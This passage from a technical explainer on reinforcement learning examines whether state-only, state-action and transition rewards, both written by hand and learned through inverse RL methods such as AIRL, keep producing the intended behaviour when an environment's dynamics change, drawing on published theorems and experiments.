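The same method applies if the designer wants different behaviour in each environment, such as A under the original odds and B under the new ones. A state-action reward would need R(A) above R(B) for the first environment and R(B) above R(A) for the second, so the program finds no solution. A transition reward that gives g for reaching the goal and f for missing it works in both environments as long as g is above f.

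Theorem 4.7 of Abel and colleagues shows that a task can be expressible in each environment separately even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. Their proof works in the two rooms if the agent has two buttons. In the first environment, button 1 leaves the agent where it is and button 2 takes it to the other room. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The task is to press button 2 in L and button 1 in R. This takes the agent to R in the first environment and to L in the second, so a state-only reward must be higher in R for the first environment and higher in L for the second.

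The proof covers only rewards on states, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for the other two forms. Their example isn't one, because a reward of 1 for each correct button press works in both environments, but a ranking of policies can confirm their suspicion. Suppose an agent starts in one of three rooms and presses one of two buttons, which ends the run. Each room has one right button. The designer ranks the policy that is right only in room 1 above the one that is right only in room 2, and ranks both above the one that is right only in room 3. But the designer ranks the policy that is right in rooms 2 and 3 above all three.

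Let w1, w2 and w3 be the extra reward for the right button in each room. If the three starting rooms are equally likely, the values 4, 3 and 2 work, because 3 + 2 > 4 > 3 > 2. If room 1 is ten times as likely as each of the others, the values 0.4, 3 and 2 work. No single set of rewards works in both cases. The first case requires w1 to be the largest, so w2 + w3 is less than 2 · w1, while the second case requires w2 + w3 to be more than 10 · w1. A transition reward doesn't help, because there is only one possible next state.

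Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will face. That is true if the task is a fixed set of policies, but many designers want a fixed outcome instead. For example, a designer who wants the agent to be in room R wants it to press different buttons in the two environments, and a reward of 1 for being in R achieves this in both.

### Learned rewards that survive a change

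Unlike a reward written by hand, a reward learned from behaviour has no designer who knows what each number stands for, and the previous section showed that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. The agent is entropy-regularised, as in the previous section.

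The three rewards in the previous section's first table show what can go wrong. All of them make the agent head for room R with probability 0.9. Now suppose the door starts to stick nine times in ten, or someone swaps the two buttons. The agent then heads for R with these probabilities, which are the same from either room:

| Learned reward | Original rooms | Door sticks nine times in ten | Buttons swapped |
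|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the policy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| State-only, 2.44 higher in R | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Third reward, with v(R) = 5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.999 |

If the true reward is state-only, the second row is correct and the other two are wrong. In the first row, the agent presses the same buttons even if their effects change. The reward there is the logarithm of the original policy, whose probabilities in each state sum to 1, so with λ = 1 every state has a value of 0 under any dynamics. Where an action leads therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice, and it copies the original policy.

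This matters in practice because a common learning method produces exactly this reward. Fu and colleagues show that if a discriminator can learn any function of state and action, its ideal solution is the logarithm of the expert's policy.

### Does a portable reward have to be state-only?

Theorem 5.2 of Fu and colleagues states that if a reward R'(s,a,s') is disentangled for all dynamics, it must be state-only. Their proof uses three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and A and B both lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. A learned reward of 1 for action a and −1 for action b produces the same best behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, the agent still chooses a under the learned reward and repeatedly visits B.

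The theorem holds only if the true reward is state-only, an assumption that appears in the appendix but not in the theorem's statement. If the true reward depends on the transition, such as 10 for reaching the goal from a particular place, a learned reward identical to it gives the right policy under all dynamics without being state-only.

Even with this assumption, the theorem holds for state-action rewards but not for transition rewards. To prove it for state-action rewards, suppose the agent's actions don't affect the next state. Under a state-only reward, the agent then chooses all actions equally often. A state-action reward produces the same behaviour only if it is the same for every action in a given state, so it must be state-only.

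Potential shaping is a counterexample for transition rewards. If the true reward is R(s), then R(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) produces the same policy under all dynamics but depends on the next state. The proof by Fu and colleagues does not cover this case because its example attaches the shaping to the action.

The theorem therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a learned reward shouldn't depend on the action if the true reward depends only on the state. The learned reward may still include shaping that depends on the next state. If the true reward includes action costs, a state-only reward will leave them out.

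### The evidence from experiments

Fu and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Like the adversarial methods in the section on timing, it trains a discriminator, but the discriminator has to use a function of the form

```
f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)
```

The second and third terms absorb any shaping, and g is the learned reward. If the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and all states are linked (the decomposability condition from the previous section), then the ideal g is the true reward plus a constant and the ideal h is the optimal value function plus a constant. The designer can also let g depend on the action to compare the two forms.

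The first test used the random worlds from the previous section. Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one world, then replaced the transition probabilities and trained a new agent on that reward. The agent did as well with the state-only reward as with the true one, but with the state-action reward it did only marginally better than an agent acting at random.

In the second test, an agent had to reach a target in a small maze. During training it had to go round the left side of a wall, but afterwards the opening was on the right. The agent reached the target consistently only with the state-only version of AIRL. State-action rewards encouraged it to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

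The third test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward from AIRL, the ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, for an average score of 130.3 over five runs. The learned reward was therefore enough to get the ant moving forwards, but its score was only about 41% of the 315.5 achieved by an ant trained on the true reward. The other methods failed to move the ant forwards. The policy that GAIL, an imitation method, had learned for the original body scored −58.8.

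A state-only reward wasn't enough on its own. Fu and colleagues also tested an older adversarial method that evaluates whole runs instead of single steps. On the disabled ant, it scored −44.8 with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one, and in the maze it scored −40.2 and −41.8, respectively. It also did badly on most tasks where the environment stayed the same, so it may have failed to learn a useful reward in either form.

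The restriction has a cost when the environment stays the same. With 50 demonstrations per task, the two versions of AIRL scored as follows (higher is better):

| Task | State-only reward | State-action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −221.5 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1089.3 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 136.4 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 891.9 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |

The state-only version did slightly worse than the state-action version on Swimmer and moderately worse on Pendulum and Ant. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored less than half as much. One possible reason is that a state-action reward can directly reward the expert's actions, whereas with a state-only reward the agent must work out how to reach good states. But this doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger on Half-Cheetah than on the other tasks.

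These experiments suit state-only rewards, since reaching a target and moving forwards are both outcomes that a state can represent. They don't test what happens when the expert also cares about how it acts, for example by avoiding jerky movements. In that case, a state-only reward might transfer the expert's goal but not its preferences about how to reach it.

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) also recommend state-only rewards for transfer and state-action rewards for efficient imitation. They criticise adversarial methods in general because the learned reward tends to depend heavily on the policy and dynamics it was trained with, and because training can be unstable. They make a similar objection to IQ-Learn, which infers the reward indirectly from learned action values.

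Fu and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. The discriminator is trained to compare the expert only with the agent's latest behaviour, so it can lose the ability to tell the agent's earlier, bad behaviour from the expert's. A new agent that starts from scratch may then get poor guidance. They partly addressed this by also training the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

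Zeng and colleagues instead look for the reward that makes the expert's observed actions most probable. Their algorithm alternates between small updates to the policy and to the reward, so it doesn't have to solve the whole control problem for each candidate reward. They report that agents trained on these rewards in changed robot simulations did better than agents trained on rewards from earlier methods.

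Their description of state-only rewards as insensitive to changes in the dynamics needs a qualification. Making a reward depend only on states prevents it from prescribing actions, but doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is the true one, as the coin-toss example in the previous section showed.

### When a learned reward is safe to reuse

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for generalisation with state-action rewards. They consider agents that maximise reward subject to safety constraints, such as a limit on the time spent in a dangerous area. They say a learning method generalises to a set of environments if all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour lead to the same behaviour as each other in each environment in the set.

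Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.12 covers all dynamics within some distance of the original, however small, combined with all possible limits on the constraints. Under their assumptions, which entropy regularisation satisfies, a method generalises to all of these combinations if and only if it recovers the true reward up to a constant. Recovering it up to shaping isn't enough, because a state-action shaping term depends on the dynamics. They prove that any neighbourhood of the original dynamics, however small, contains two sets of dynamics that share no shaping terms except constants.

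The theorem rules out a guarantee of identical behaviour, but it doesn't imply that a small change does much harm. The harm depends on the size of the change and the error in the reward. If the door in the two rooms starts to stick one time in five, the three rewards in the earlier table make the agent head for R with probabilities of 0.90, 0.895 and 0.89, a difference that hardly matters.

Constraints are another source of error. In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, and the second is worth 2 more than the first. The agent would take the second action 88% of the time, but a safety rule limits this to 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a difference of only 1.1. An observer who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because any larger value would produce the same behaviour. If the rule is later dropped, neither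 observer can predict how often the agent will take the second action.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a test for when a restricted kind of reward avoids the ambiguity. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, such as "the agent is in room R". If no combination of the features, except one that is zero everywhere, equals a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs, then the observer can recover the true reward exactly. Written with matrices, the condition is

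```
rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ
```

In this formula, Φ is the matrix of features, not a potential, and Ξ contains the shaping terms and the constraint costs. A designer who knows the original dynamics can check the condition. In the two-room example without constraints, a single feature for being in R passes the test, because no shaping term gives a reward for R and nothing for L. Adding a feature for L makes the test fail, because the two features can then express a constant reward, which is also a shaping term. That failure is harmless, but failures with other features can be serious.

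They tried this on a grid of 36 squares with two restricted areas, using state-only rewards throughout. One kind of reward had a separate value for each of the 20 squares on the edge and passed the test. The other had a value for every square and failed it. After learning, they removed the restrictions and measured how far each agent fell short of the best possible result:

| Method | Shortfall with restrictions | Shortfall without restrictions |
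|---|---|---|
| Knows the restrictions, 20 values | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Knows the restrictions, 36 values | almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the restrictions, 20 values | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the restrictions, 36 values | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Of the two methods that ignored the restrictions, the more flexible one fitted the original setting ten times better but did twice as badly after the change. It could more easily fit the expert's caution by giving the restricted squares a low reward, and that low reward remained after the restrictions were removed. A good fit in the original environment is therefore weak evidence that a reward will transfer. The experiment changed only the restrictions, so it doesn't test transfer to new dynamics.

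### Learned transition rewards

Transition rewards did best in the opening example, where the designer wrote them by hand. But they can be the least reliable form when an observer infers them from behaviour, because the rewards for different outcomes can be changed as long as their average stays the same. This freedom is called S'-redistribution.

Suppose the observer somehow knows that A is worth exactly 8 under the original odds. All of these rewards fit:

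| Reward for reaching the goal | Reward for missing it | Average at 0.8 | Average at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| 14 | −16 | 8 | −13 |

After the odds change, A could seem to be worth anything. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that the same is true of every state-action pair whose next-state probabilities have changed. The observer can choose any new average for such a pair and find a transition reward that has this average and still fits all the original behaviour. The proof solves just two equations for each pair, one for the old probabilities and one for the new, and these always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

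Skalse and colleagues conclude that behaviour in one environment is too ambiguous to guarantee that a reward learned from it will transfer to another. The result covers every kind of data that depends only on the expected values of actions, including demonstrations by an entropy-regularised agent. An algorithm may still happen to select a sensible reward, but that depends on its built-in biases, not on the data.

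This kind of ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes a state-action or state-only reward, but that assumption may be wrong. If the true reward is 10 for reaching the goal, the only state-action reward that fits the data is the average, 8, which will be wrong if the odds of reaching the goal change.

More varied data are a better solution. If the observer also learns that A is worth 1 under the new odds, only the first row of the table remains possible. Comparisons of recorded outcomes help too, as they did with the sticking door. Neither kind of data reveals the reward for a transition that never occurs in it, such as falling down a staircase that the training building didn't have.

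### Choosing a form when the dynamics may change

A number in a reward belongs to an action if it should stay the same even when the action leads somewhere else. A penalty for the energy used in running is one example. A bonus for turning left because the exit is on the left should instead be given for reaching the exit, since turning left may lead elsewhere if the environment changes. Many tasks need both kinds of number, and a transition reward can combine them by subtracting the penalty for the action from the reward for the outcome.

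For a handwritten reward, this combination is usually the safest choice. The main risk is that the designer has to choose rewards for transitions that are currently impossible. If a table has zeros for those transitions, or a program ignores them, the reward may be wrong once they become possible. Designers who need a state-action reward for a particular algorithm should keep the original transition reward, so that they can average it again when the transition probabilities change.

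A state-only reward is a good choice if the task is entirely about outcomes and the state records them. It can't prescribe actions, which protects it against the failures in this section, but it also can't penalize them directly. The designer should check that the state describes what matters ("charging") and not a stand-in for it ("in square 5").

If a reward is learned from demonstrations in a single environment and the expert seems to care only about outcomes, a state-only reward is the most defensible starting point. The test in the previous section can show whether a state-only reward fits the behaviour and whether it is unique. If none fits, an agent trained on a state-action reward may imitate the expert better, but it may also repeat the expert's actions after they have stopped working. Learning a transition reward requires data from several environments or comparisons of outcomes,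 because demonstrations alone can't distinguish success from failure.

Whether a reward is defined on states, actions or transitions, the designer can easily test it before deployment by changing the dynamics in a simulator, for example by swapping two actions, blocking a path or altering transition probabilities. The designer then trains a new agent on the same reward and checks whether it still pursues the intended outcome. The agent has to be new because a policy trained before the change can fail even if the reward is right.
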